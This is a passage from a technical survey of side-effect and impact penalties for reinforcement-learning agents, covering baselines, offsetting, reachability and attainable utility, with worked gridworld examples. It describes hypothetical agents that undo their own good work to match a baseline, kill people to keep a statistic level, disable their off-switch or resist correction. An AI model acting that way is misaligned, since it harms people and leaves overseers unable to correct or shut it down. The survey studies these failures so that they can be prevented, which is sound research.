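They calculate both values in a gridworld with one place that people want to reach and another that they want to avoid. By the time the agent becomes available, people have already moved towards the good place, and without the agent they would tend to get closer still. V⊥ is 0 and V₀ is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from how good things already are and 3.7 from the improvements still to come.

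These figures also show how harmful interference can be, although Marklund and colleagues do not use them this way. An agent that froze the world in its starting state would earn 4.1, which is 47% of the way down from V₀ to V⊥. A penalty with the starting state as its baseline would be zero for that agent. However, V₀ cannot easily replace the baseline in a penalty, because computing it requires the true reward, which the designer could not write down.

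### When every action changes everything

Some environments, such as the weather, are so sensitive that any action soon leads to a very different state. Lindner and colleagues argue that every action then looks high-impact, whether the baseline is inaction since the start or inaction at the last step, so the agent is pushed to do nothing. They are less worried if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have this effect, since the agent can do most jobs without them. If ordinary movement has this effect, the agent can hardly work at all. Better predictions make the problem worse, because the agent foresees more of the consequences. But making the agent predict badly isn't a solution, since it needs good predictions to avoid real damage.

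Arbital describes what seems to be the opposite danger. If every action incurs the maximum penalty, the penalty no longer affects which action the agent chooses, so the agent has no reason to avoid causing a hurricane on purpose. The same penalty can create both dangers. Suppose that doing nothing earns 0, a careful plan earns 10, and a careless plan that causes a hurricane earns 11. Both plans disturb the weather and incur a penalty of λ. The agent never chooses the careful plan, because it prefers the careless plan if λ is below 11 and doing nothing if λ is above 11.

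Armstrong and Levinstein want to ignore changes that nobody could have predicted. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast had a large effect, but so might many other trivial things, and they do not want to call it high-impact. Their penalty therefore compares probabilities. Lindner and colleagues recommended developing this idea into a working penalty, and in 2021 they knew of no one who had done so.

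Suppose half of all days are stormy, and lifting a finger turns every stormy day calm and every calm day stormy. The weather then differs every time we compare a single history with and without the action. But the probability of a storm is 50% either way, so comparing probabilities shows no impact. Occupancy penalties average over chance in the same way, which helps only as long as the agent is uncertain. If it could predict every storm, lifting a finger would again make a measurable difference.

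One objection on Arbital is that an agent might release poison as long as it did not know who would be hurt. Comparing probabilities can avoid this if the state includes the number of people who fall ill, because the agent can predict that this number will rise without knowing who the victims will be.

### Coarse features

Armstrong and Levinstein's other reply is to describe the world only by their long list of variables, or coarse features, and to treat two worlds as the same if all the features match. The designer has to leave out features that depend too directly on whether the AI is running. The AI's own electricity consumption would reveal whether it is on, but the whole county's consumption might not. Without this grouping, the two distributions would share no worlds, since the AI is on in every world of one and off in every world of the other. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that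 KL divergence would then be infinite whatever the AI did.

Grouping states can reduce total variation, KL divergence or chi-squared divergence, but never increase them. It can therefore remove the penalty for harmful changes as well as harmless ones, and the choice of features can create an interference incentive. Suppose the sushi can be on the belt, off the belt or eaten, and the baseline is the starting state. If the agent pushes the sushi off the belt after one step, the total variation is 0.9, the same as for leaving it alone. If the designer groups "on the belt" and "off the belt" as "uneaten", the total variation falls to zero for pushing the sushi off but stays at 0.9 for leaving it alone.

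Lindner and colleagues raise two objections to coarse features. First, using coarse features doesn't make the environment any less sensitive, so a small action may still change something as coarse as the weather in a particular place. Second, an advanced AI might benefit from changing how it represents the world, and the designer would then lose control of how coarse the features are.

Naiff and Goel add that large-scale features are not necessarily the important ones. They repeat an example in which an AI's actions leave the Earth very slightly unbalanced, which shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. They conclude that the designer has to choose features people care about, so some of the work the penalty was supposed to save remains.

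A very capable AI might also keep the chosen features steady by force. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the mathematics of reduced impact help needed* predicted that such an AI would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out butterfly effects and keep the world on its coarse baseline path. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an AI in control of the world could set the features to any values, but they hope that with billions of features the penalty would stop it before it gained that much control.

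According to Lindner and colleagues, agents face pressure to do nothing because the penalty doesn't distinguish minor changes from serious ones. It rarely matters if an agent alters the weather slightly by moving around, but it matters a great deal if it causes a hurricane. They think this distinction should be built into the deviation measure, not the baseline.

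## Why would an agent undo its own work, and when should it?

Offsetting means undoing the effects of one's own earlier actions to bring the world back to the baseline. The standard example comes from Krakovna and colleagues' sushi gridworld paper. A vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off, and the designer wants it to do that and then do nothing more. But the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so with the inaction baseline the agent keeps incurring a penalty for as long as the vase is whole. It can do better by collecting the reward, putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break, because the world then matches the baseline again.

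Krakovna at first called this "overcompensation", in a passage quoted in the post *Worrying about the Vase*. The cause given there is a penalty that treats saving a vase as being as large a change as breaking one. Some penalties count only irreversible losses, so they don't penalize saving the vase and give the agent no reason to undo it.

In a more alarming example from Arbital, an AI cures cancer with as little impact as possible, then kills enough people to keep the world's death rate where it was.

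### The vase in terms of occupancy

Krakovna and colleagues compare single states, but a penalty on occupancy can create the same incentive. Let γ be 0.9, and let the vase be on the belt, off the belt or broken. To keep the sums short, suppose a vase on the belt breaks after one step unless the agent lifts it. An agent that lifts the vase and then replaces it has the vase on the belt at step 0, off it at step 1, on it again at step 2, and broken from step 3 onwards. The occupancies are:

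| What the agent does | On the belt | Off the belt | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Lifts the vase and leaves it off | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Lifts the vase and puts it back | 0.181 | 0.09 | 0.729 |

If the agent is rewarded only once for the rescue, it earns the same reward whether or not it puts the vase back. The total variation distance from the inaction baseline is 0.9 for leaving the vase off and 0.171 for putting it back, so any positive penalty weight makes the agent put it back. A penalty of 1 at every step where the agent's vase is in a different state from the baseline's vase gives the same totals. If the agent leaves the vase off, the two vases differ from step 1 onwards, for a total of 0.9. If it puts the vase back, they differ only at steps 1 and 2, for a total of 0.09 + 0.081 = 0.171.

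Chi-squared divergence is infinite in both cases, because the vase is never off the belt when the agent does nothing. An agent with this penalty doesn't offset, but only because it never rescues the vase.

The results depend on the baseline policy. For example, the baseline might lift the vase and leave it off in some runs and do nothing in the rest.

| Share of runs in which the baseline saves the vase | Total variation, left off | Total variation, put back | Chi-squared, left off | Chi-squared, put back |
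|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.171 | infinite | infinite |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.081 | 8.1 | 0.074 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.1 | 5.24 |

Putting the vase back incurs a smaller penalty than leaving it off if the baseline saves the vase less than 55% of the time under total variation, or less than about 56% under chi-squared. Above those thresholds, leaving it off incurs the smaller penalty. The choice of baseline policy thus determines which behaviour the agent prefers, and the choice between these two divergences hardly matters here. An agent held close to a policy that already does the job well has little reason to undo the job's effects, because that policy's occupancy includes them, whereas the occupancy of a do-nothing baseline does not.

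An occupancy penalty also lets an agent offset its effects in one run with its effects in another. In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent in a room where, one time in ten, a human knocks over a vase. They want the agent not to interfere with the human in those runs, and not to knock over the vase itself in the others. They would therefore compare each run with what would have happened under the baseline policy given the same chance events.

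An occupancy penalty compares only how often each state occurs across all runs. If the agent's task is to keep people out of the room, the human never reaches the vase, so it survives more often than in the baseline. The agent can remove this difference by smashing the vase in one run out of ten. The killings in Arbital's example balance a statistic in much the same way. Averaging over chance events helps in environments as sensitive to small changes as the weather, but it also makes this offsetting possible. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how to compare runs under the same chance events outside a simulator.

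### Looking back only one step

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. In its example, a robot rescues things people have thrown away by mistake, such as a vase on a conveyor belt. Each action is compared only with doing nothing at that step, so the robot is penalised once for lifting the vase, when it earns the reward. After that, doing nothing would keep the vase off the belt, so leaving it there matches the baseline.

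Putting the vase back is a new change, so it incurs a new penalty. If lifting and replacing the vase each incur a penalty of 1, the discounted total is 0.1 for an agent that lifts it at step 0 and leaves it off, and 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 for an agent that puts it back at step 1. Leaving the vase off now incurs the smaller penalty, and an agent that never acts incurs none.

However, this baseline misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. One step later, the vase is still whole, in mid-air. When it hits the ground, the comparison shows no difference, because doing nothing at the last step would also have led to a broken vase. Likewise, if the penalty counts only broken vases, an agent could put a vase on the conveyor belt without being penalized.

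The usual fix is the inaction rollout, a simulation of what would follow if the agent did nothing more. Krakovna and colleagues compare the rollouts from the actual state and the baseline state at every step, weighting the difference k steps ahead by (1−γ)γᵏ. If the agent puts a vase back on the belt, the vase is whole at k = 0 and broken from k = 1 onwards, whereas a vase left off the belt stays whole. With γ = 0.9, the penalty is 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at only one later step, which is simpler but misses anything that happens afterwards.

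Using a rollout can make a large difference to the penalty. In an example from Turner and colleagues, people will shut an agent down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. The penalty is for changes in attainable utility, here under a reward function that gives 1 for every step the agent stays on. Without a rollout, disabling the switch straight away incurs a penalty of only 1, because an agent that waited could still disable it at the next step. With a rollout, the comparison is with being shut down, and the penalty is 1/(1−γ), which is 250 for the discount factor of 0.996 used in their experiments.

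### When undoing is right

Krakovna and colleagues later argued against the stepwise baseline because some offsetting is useful. In their example, an agent must open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent should therefore close the door behind it, undoing its own action.

With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent has no reason to close the door. When it opens the door, the rollout shows that the vase will break if it does nothing more, so it incurs the penalty immediately, whether or not it later closes the door. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the broken vase is now part of the baseline. Leaving the door open adds nothing to the penalty, while closing it takes time. If the penalty also covers changes for the better, closing the door adds to it.

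The baseline of inaction since the start gives the right result here, because the vase would have survived if the agent had stayed at home. Suppose the state records only whether the vase is whole, and the vase breaks at step 2 if the door stays open. With γ = 0.9, the total variation distance between the agent's state occupancy and the baseline's is 0.81 if the agent leaves the door open and 0 if it closes the door. The penalty therefore makes the agent close the door, but it also makes an agent put a vase back on the belt.

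*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing on LessWrong as Vika, 2020) gives a second example, with higher stakes. An agent driving a car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and the car then keeps its speed unless the agent brakes. Further along the road, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The stepwise baseline with rollouts penalises the agent for accelerating, because doing nothing afterwards would kill the pedestrian. Once the agent has accelerated, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, and braking is a departure from it.

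Armstrong commented that this example shows that a penalty must distinguish a dead pedestrian from a pigeon that has flown off the road. Vika replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect it has set in motion, including the pigeon's flight, and that the deviation measure should separate the two cases. That answer keeps the baseline simple, but the penalty then protects the pedestrian only if both the baseline and the deviation measure are chosen correctly.

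On this view, whether the agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task. Keeping the vase intact is part of the task, because the designer wanted it taken off the belt so that it would not break. The agent opened the door only to get to the shop, so the open door is not part of the task.

Lindner and colleagues point out another fault of rollouts. A rollout simulates the agent taking one action and then freezing, so if the agent jumps, the rollout leaves out everything it would do to land safely. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead. An agent that plans to close the door would then incur no penalty for a broken vase when it opens the door. But this only helps if the agent sticks to its plan. Once the door is open, leaving it open still incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline, so an agent that reconsiders at that point has no reason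 to close it.

Armstrong argues in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that the stepwise baseline also fails when an agent delegates its work, and in *(In)action rollouts* that rollouts do not fully solve this. Krakovna disputed how serious the problem is, but acknowledged that the agent can also incur a penalty for every turn of the wheel on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. If the car was parked when the agent took over, the baseline of inaction since the start avoids these repeated penalties, because in that baseline the car never moves.

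### Rewarding the finished task

Krakovna and colleagues propose keeping the baseline of inaction since the start, allowing offsetting, and using the task reward to protect the effects the designer wants. They think it is reasonable to expect the task reward to cover keeping a rescued vase safe, because that is part of the task, even though a designer cannot list everything to avoid. The designer would reward the agent for every step at which the vase is safe, instead of once for lifting it.

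Suppose the reward is 1 for each step at which the vase is off the belt, and the penalty is λ times the total variation distance from doing nothing. The totals are then:

- Lift the vase and leave it off: 0.9 − 0.9λ
- Lift the vase and put it back: 0.09 − 0.171λ
- Do nothing: 0

For any λ below 1, the agent lifts the vase and leaves it off. For any λ above 1, it lets the vase break.

Where such a reward is hard to write, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state each time the agent collects a task reward. This gives the right behavior in both examples. On the conveyor belt, the agent is rewarded for lifting the vase, so the new baseline has the vase safely off the belt, and putting it back would move the agent away from that baseline. In the door example, the agent collects nothing until it reaches the shop, so until then the baseline is still the house with its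 door closed and its vase whole, and the agent has a reason to close the door.

Restarting the baseline after a reward works only if rewards come solely when the agent has achieved something the designer wants to keep. If the designer added a small reward for getting out of the front door, to speed up learning, the baseline would restart with the door open. Vika also keeps the rollouts at each restart and at the end of the run, because delayed effects could otherwise go unpenalized.

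Another of Vika's suggestions comes close to an occupancy penalty. To avoid a baseline that depends on the time step, Vika proposes calculating a single penalty at the beginning by simulating the agent's whole policy and doing nothing, then comparing the two. In a comment, Vika adds that the designer could pick a random number of steps N, run both policies for N steps and compare the states they reach. Vika does not mention occupancy measures, but if N has probability (1−γ)γᴺ, the distribution of the state each policy reaches is exactly that policy's state occupancy. However, this method compares two states at the same time step, whereas an occupancy penalty compares the two distributions as a whole.

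Lindner and colleagues give three objections to rewarding the agent for being in states where the task is complete. One is that those states may still contain side effects. A reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work may also be large enough to make it pursue those states whatever else it damages. A total variation penalty offers little protection against this. An agent that has saved the vase already spends 0.9 of its discounted time in states that the inaction baseline never visits. If it also breaks a lamp when it lifts the vase, that fraction is still 0.9, so the penalty does not change.

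They also point out that many tasks are never finished and give reward bit by bit, such as cleaning an office where people keep dropping litter. Restarting the baseline doesn't help in these tasks either. If the agent earns reward at every step, the baseline restarts at every step, which makes it the stepwise inaction baseline again.

Their remaining objection is that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off. In the vase example, an agent that leaves the vase off the belt earns 0.9 if it runs indefinitely, but only 0.31 if people switch it off at step 5 and the rewards stop. With a single reward for lifting the vase, it would lose nothing by being switched off then. The objection is weaker if the reward continues to depend on the vase after the agent is off, since the vase stays safe without it. The designer would then have to count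 rewards beyond the end of the agent's run, and the agent could still have a reason to stay on to guard the vase.

Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is an unsolved problem that calls for a new baseline. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise based on time. They think an agent should often undo short-term effects, such as an open door, but that reversing old changes can do serious harm because people may have made decisions that depend on them. The agent could therefore plan a limited number of steps ahead and compare its plan with doing nothing over the same period. This would give it a reason to offset effects within that period but not to reverse older ones. However, the penalty would miss effects that appear after the period ends.

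However, time alone does not separate good offsetting from bad, because an agent can put the vase back on the belt as quickly as it can close the door. Naiff and Goel accept that some undesirable offsetting would remain, and hope it would not be too harmful if it is short-term.

Lindner and colleagues prefer to use cause and effect to decide what the agent may undo. If the designer has a causal graph, a diagram of which things in the environment influence which others, it shows what follows from reaching the goal. The agent would not be allowed to interfere with those consequences, but could undo anything else. The vase survives because the agent took it off the belt, so the agent would have to leave it alone. Reaching the shop did not cause the door to be open, so the agent could close it. This covers tasks with a definite goal, but they leave open how to extend it to tasks where the agent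 earns reward along the way.

Arbital had already considered a similar rule, which penalizes nothing that follows from completing the task, and found it too permissive. Suppose an AI has to paint all cars pink and uses tiny self-copying machines to do it. The rule would exempt people noticing their pink cars, but also the further spread of the machines, because both follow from the finished task. One possible way to separate them is to exempt only consequences shared by most ways of painting a car, which would include people noticing but not the release of self-copying machines. But if the task is to shut down a nuclear plant, the designer wants the AI to prevent any release of radioactivity, even if some release is typical.

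Arbital suggests that if no general rule can separate the two kinds of consequence, the designer could list the few that are acceptable. After a cure for cancer, for example, people may notice that they feel healthier, and more of them will be alive and using resources. The AI would leave those effects alone and minimize all its others.

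## How can a penalty tell a large change from a small one?

Total variation, KL divergence and chi-squared divergence don't account for how different two states are. Suppose a baseline policy spends 98% of its discounted time in an untouched room, 1% in the same room with a chair moved, and 1% in the room with a vase broken. With γ = 0.9, an agent that moves the chair at step 0 spends 10% of its discounted time in the untouched room and 90% in the room with the moved chair. An agent that breaks the vase at step 0 spends 10% in the untouched room and 90% in the room with the broken vase. For both agents, total variation is 0.89, KL divergence is 3.82 and chi-squared divergence is 80.0.

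The divergence formulas use only the probabilities of the states, so swapping the labels "chair" and "vase" changes nothing. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that compare distributions, describes such divergences as comparing densities pointwise. A baseline can supply some of the missing information about which change is larger if it comes from people who often move chairs and rarely break vases. A baseline of doing nothing can't supply any, because it never moves chairs or breaks vases.

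What separates the chair from the vase is that somebody can put the chair back. Penalties based on reachability measure this.

### How hard is it to get back?

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x, written ρ(x,y) here, as

ρ(x,y) = max over policies of E[γᵣᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor of its own. If the policy never arrives, N is infinite and contributes zero. A program can compute reachability by working backwards from the target:

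- ρ(y,y) = 1
- ρ(x,y) = γᵣ maxₐ Σ_z P(z|x,a) ρ(z,y), for x ≠ y

The second line uses the action that makes y easiest to reach, on average, from the next state z, and multiplies the result by γᵣ. Suppose putting the chair back takes three steps and γᵣ is 0.99. The reachability of the untouched room is then 0.97 from the room with the moved chair, rising to 0.98, 0.99 and finally 1 as the chair is put back. From the room with the broken vase, it is 0.

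The simplest deviation measure built on this is unreachability:

d(s,b) = 1 − ρ(s,b),

where s is the agent's state and b the baseline state. It gives 0.03 for the chair and 1 for the vase. But 1 is also the maximum, and any irreversible act reaches it. In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues point out that breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire would then count the same. An agent whose task requires one broken egg has already incurred the full penalty, so it has no further reason to spare the kitchen.

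### Counting what the agent has lost

Relative reachability fixes this by looking beyond the baseline state to every state the agent could have reached from it:

d(s,b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(ρ(b,x) − ρ(s,x), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. Each state x contributes the amount by which it has become harder to reach, and states that have become easier to reach contribute nothing.

A room with two vases, A and B, that can't be mended has four possible states: both whole, only A whole, only B whole, and neither whole. If γᵣ is 1, each state counts as either reachable or not. From "both whole", the agent can reach all four states by breaking vases. If it breaks B, it can still reach "only A whole" and "neither whole" but not the other two, so relative reachability is 2/4. If it breaks both vases, it can reach only "neither whole", so relative reachability is 3/4. Unreachability is 1 in both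 cases.

Under relative reachability, each broken vase adds less to the penalty than the one before. Each breakage halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so breaking k vases gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2ᵏ, however many vases there are. Breaking one vase out of a hundred gives 0.5, and breaking all hundred gives just under 1. Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability partly because unreachability gives the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability does give a higher penalty for the hundred, but less than twice as high, and once an agent has broken ten vases, breaking the rest adds less than 0.001.

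The usual test for this property is a small puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simulated environments for safety research. It resembles the game Sokoban, in which a player can push boxes but not pull them. A box stands between the agent and its goal on a grid of six squares by six. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a slightly longer route that pushes the box to the right. The goal is worth 50 and each move costs 1. The designer also keeps a hidden score, which deducts 5 for leaving the box against a wall and 10 for leaving it in a corner. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the puzzle for agents built on language models, gives the totals:

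| Route | Reward the agent sees | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box down into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Go round and push it right | 43 | 43 |

The puzzle is harder than the vase on the shortest path because no route is fully reversible. If the agent pushes the box right, it can later push it back, but it ends up on the other side of the box and cannot restore the starting state. The unreachability penalty is therefore 1 on both routes, and the agent takes the shorter one. The relative reachability penalty is higher for pushing the box into the corner, because the agent then loses every state in which the box is anywhere else.

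### From states to goals

A count of states gives every state the same importance. Turner and colleagues replaced the states with goals. They take a set of auxiliary reward functions, which have nothing to do with the agent's task, and ask how well the agent could still do at each of them. The attainable utility of state s under a reward function r is

V_r(s) = max over policies of E[Σₖ γᵏ r(sₖ)], starting from s,

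and the deviation measure is the average of |V_r(b) − V_r(s)| over the set.

Krakovna and colleagues put both measures into one form, which they call a value-difference measure:

d(s,b) = Σₓ wₓ f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s)).

Here x ranges over sources of value, wₓ is the weight of each, and f turns a difference into a penalty. For relative reachability, the sources are the states, Vₓ is the reachability of state x, and f penalizes losses and ignores gains. For attainable utility, the sources are the auxiliary reward functions and f is the absolute value. Relative reachability is a special case of attainable utility in which f counts only losses and each state has its own reward function, which gives a reward of 1 for reaching that state, at most once per run.

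The choice of auxiliary rewards determines how the penalty grows. Suppose each of the two vases has its own reward function, which gives 1 for every step the vase is whole. With γ = 0.9, each function has an attainable utility of 10 while its vase is whole and 0 once it is broken.

| What the agent breaks | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
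| One vase | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Both vases | 1 | 0.75 | 10 |

With these rewards, the second vase adds as much to the penalty as the first. But a designer has to think of the vases to write a reward for each one, and the penalty was supposed to make that unnecessary. Turner and colleagues therefore drew the auxiliary rewards at random, giving each state an independent value between 0 and 1.

Random goals can protect vases because an agent with more states to choose from can usually find a better one. If the agent can settle in any of m states, and plans far enough ahead that travel time does not matter, it can attain the best of m random values, which averages m/(m+1). This average is 0.8 with both vases whole, 0.67 with one and 0.5 with none. Breaking vases therefore lowers what the agent could attain on average, even though no single random reward has much to do with them.

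Turner and colleagues give a further reason to expect this outside toy examples: very different goals often depend on the same things. In their factory example, spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with every goal that needs its widgets. They do not assume that the correct reward is among the auxiliary ones, but they hope that an agent that stays able to pursue many goals will also stay able to pursue the right one.

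### The attainable utility preservation penalty

As a training method, the idea is called attainable utility preservation. Turner and colleagues state it in terms of Q-values, where Q_i(s,a) is the most the agent can earn under auxiliary reward i if it takes action a in state s and then does its best. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, they define

- PENALTY(s,a) = Σᵢ |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)|
- SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Q_i(s,∅)
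- R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · PENALTY(s,a) / SCALE(s)

The penalty compares each action with doing nothing at the same step, so the stepwise inaction baseline is built in. Inaction rollouts are added to account for delayed effects. Dividing by SCALE makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards, provided none of those rewards is negative. A designer can also divide by the penalty of some mild action.

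In the example with two vases and two rewards, with γ = 0.9, doing nothing is worth 10 under each reward, so SCALE is 20. Breaking A leaves 1 under the first reward, for the current step, and 10 under the second, so PENALTY is 9 and the ratio is 0.45. With only B left, SCALE drops to 10, so breaking B has the same PENALTY of 9 but a ratio of 0.9. The second breakage counts twice as much as the first because the penalty is a share of what the agent could still attain, whereas under relative reachability it counts half as much. If the agent breaks both vases in one action, however, the ratio is 18/20 = 0.9, less than the total of 1.35 for breaking them one after the other. A later version of the penalty removes this quirk by dropping SCALE and taking a plain average over the auxiliary rewards.

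Attainable utility also takes less computation than relative reachability. Relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, and a world with a million states has a trillion pairs. Attainable utility requires one set of Q-values for each auxiliary reward, which an agent can learn with the same algorithm it uses for its task.

### Discounting, gains and the off switch

Two further choices apply to both measures. The first is whether to discount reachability. With γᵣ = 1, reachability is the probability that the agent could ever get to a state, so only irreversible changes count. An agent could then mess up a house without penalty as long as somebody could tidy it up. With γᵣ below 1, reversible changes count too, and they count more the longer they take to undo.

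Discounting penalises ordinary movement. If an agent stands at the left end of a row of three squares and γᵣ = 0.9, the reachabilities of the squares are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. If it steps to the middle, they become 0.9, 1 and 0.9. It has lost 0.1 on the left square and gained 0.1 and 0.09 on the others, so relative reachability is 0.1/3 = 0.033, although only the agent has moved. Discounting also considers only time. Krakovna and colleagues note that a state one step away counts as easy to reach even if that step would incur a huge negative reward.

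The other choice is whether to penalise only losses or all changes. In the row of squares, counting gains as well would raise the penalty from 0.033 to 0.097. The argument for counting gains concerns the off switch, though gains seem welcome at first sight because nobody minds if an agent becomes better able to do what people want.

Suppose people are about to switch the agent off. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to attain any reward, so the baseline value of every auxiliary reward is 0. If it disables the switch, it stays on and can attain, say, 10, so the difference V(b) − V(s) is −10. A measure that counts only losses gives this a penalty of 0, while one that counts all changes gives it a penalty of 10. Turner and colleagues adopted the absolute value because the agent has to remain able to pursue the correct goal, and people also have to remain able to give it that goal. The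 same measure gives the agent no reason to switch itself off when the default is to stay on, because that is also a change.

Krakovna and colleagues accept the argument but note that a penalty on all changes also discourages improvements, such as a ramp that makes a room accessible. Designers still disagree about whether to penalise all changes. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses attainable utility with the stepwise inaction baseline but penalises only decreases, because it holds that only negative effects deserve punishment. By the argument above, that penalty does not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch.

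Empowerment, an older quantity, only partly serves the same purpose. It measures an agent's control over its surroundings as the highest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the future state. In a deterministic environment, this is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about. An agent that maximised empowerment would avoid breaking things, but it would also stop people from eating sushi, because that would reduce the agent's control.

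Penalising only a fall in empowerment below the baseline does not work either, because empowerment depends on how many states the agent can reach, not on which ones. Suppose a visitor is going to break vase B, leaving only A, but the agent saves B and smashes A. With either vase left, the agent can bring about two states, one vase or none, so its empowerment is one bit. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 1/4 because the state "only A" can no longer be reached. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point with an agent that destroys one object on a conveyor belt and puts another in its place. Turner and colleagues add that empowerment changes with how the designer encodes the agent's actions.

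### Why should an agent keep its options open?

So far, the case for these measures has been that they give sensible answers in examples. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, looked for a problem whose solution would be such a penalty. In their game, a human knows the true reward function and the agent knows only a probability distribution over the possibilities. At each step, the human reveals the true reward with probability p, whatever the agent has done. From then on, the agent acts optimally for that reward. The problem is to decide how the agent should act before the reward is revealed.

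The agent's score has two parts: the reward it collects before the revelation, and the reward it can still collect afterwards. Before the revelation it can do no better than go by R̄, the average of the possible reward functions. After it, the agent earns V*_R(s), the most that anyone could earn under the true reward R from the state s in which the news arrives. They prove that the best waiting policy is the best policy for an ordinary reward,

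R′(s) = (1−p) R̄(s) + p E[V*_R(s)],

with a discount factor of (1−p)γ in place of γ. The average E is over the possible true rewards. Dividing by 1−p and subtracting what a do-nothing policy would have had at the same step i gives something that looks much like an impact penalty:

R̄(sᵢ) − p/(1−p) · E[V*_R(bᵢ) − V*_R(sᵢ)],

where bᵢ is the baseline state, and the average now also covers chance in the baseline.

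Suppose the human is equally likely to want a vase whole or broken, and the agent earns 1 for each step the vase is as the human wants. The average reward R̄ is then 0.5 whatever the agent does, so it gives no reason to spare the vase. But with γ = 0.9, an agent with a whole vase can earn 10 if the human wants it whole and 9 if the human wants it broken, since breaking it takes one step. That averages 9.5. An agent with a broken vase can earn 10 if the human wants it broken and 0 otherwise, which averages 5. The difference of 4.5 arises entirely because breaking a vase is easier than mending one. If p is 0.1, the penalty weight p/(1−p) is 1/9, and the agent loses 0.5 for each step it spends with a broken vase. If p is 0.5, it loses 4.5 per step. The agent should therefore give more weight to being ready when it expects to learn sooner what people want.

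The derivation does not yield any of the penalties above, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. In the derived formula, gains offset losses one for one, whereas the working penalties either ignore gains or penalise them. The agent also cannot influence the baseline's value at any step of the derived formula, so removing the baseline would not change the best policy. The baseline matters in the working penalties only because the function f treats values above it differently from values below it. Turner and colleagues call the choice of baseline and of f "more of an art than a science".

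A more serious gap between the game and reality again involves the off switch. In the game, the agent can't delay the revelation. A real agent that earned a bonus for its own abilities might try to prevent people from correcting it, or wander too far away for them to reach, and the paper warns of both. The human in the game also has to supply the probabilities of the possible true rewards, which may be as hard to write down as the reward itself.

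### Future tasks

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues had reached a similar place from another direction. Side effects matter, they argue, because people may later want something else done in the same surroundings. An agent that breaks a vase on its way across a room cannot afterwards put flowers in it. They therefore give the agent a bonus for its ability to carry out a future task, drawn at random, from wherever its present task leaves off. Each future task i is to reach one particular state, and by default all states are equally likely. The bonus in state s is

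β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) ρ(s,i),

where F(i) is the probability of task i, ρ is reachability, and β sets the importance of future tasks. D is 1 at the end of the run and 1−γ before it, because they interpret discounting as a probability of 1−γ that any given step is the last. If the only possible future task is to return to the starting state, the bonus reduces to a reward for reversibility. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli describe the method as roughly a special case of their game, with one possible true reward for each state.

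To stop this bonus from encouraging interference, the baseline filter uses a second, imaginary agent. This agent follows the baseline policy during the present task, then pursues the same future goal as the real agent. Whichever reaches the goal first waits for the other, and the real agent receives the bonus only when both have arrived.

Take the sushi again, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. The human eats it after one step unless the agent holds it in place, and two future tasks are equally likely: to have the sushi on the belt, and to have it eaten. The total discounted bonuses are:

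| What the agent does | Bonus alone | Bonus with the imaginary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the sushi alone | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| Holds it in place | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Without the imaginary agent, holding the sushi keeps both tasks possible and nearly doubles the bonus. Adding the imaginary agent makes leaving the sushi alone the better choice. The first task then gives no reward from step 1 onwards, because in the baseline world the human has already eaten. The second task gives a little less than it would have, because the real agent still has to let the human eat.

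When nothing is left to chance, the slower agent determines the arrival time, so each goal contributes the smaller of ρ(s,i) and ρ(b,i). The shortfall from the baseline's own value is then

ρ(b,i) − min(ρ(s,i), ρ(b,i)) = max(ρ(b,i) − ρ(s,i), 0),

which is the term that relative reachability adds up. Krakovna and colleagues draw this connection themselves. It gives relative reachability a justification it had lacked, at least in a deterministic world and with the baseline of inaction since the start. It also brings along the weakness with off switches, since this measure counts only losses.

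### Adding distance to an occupancy penalty

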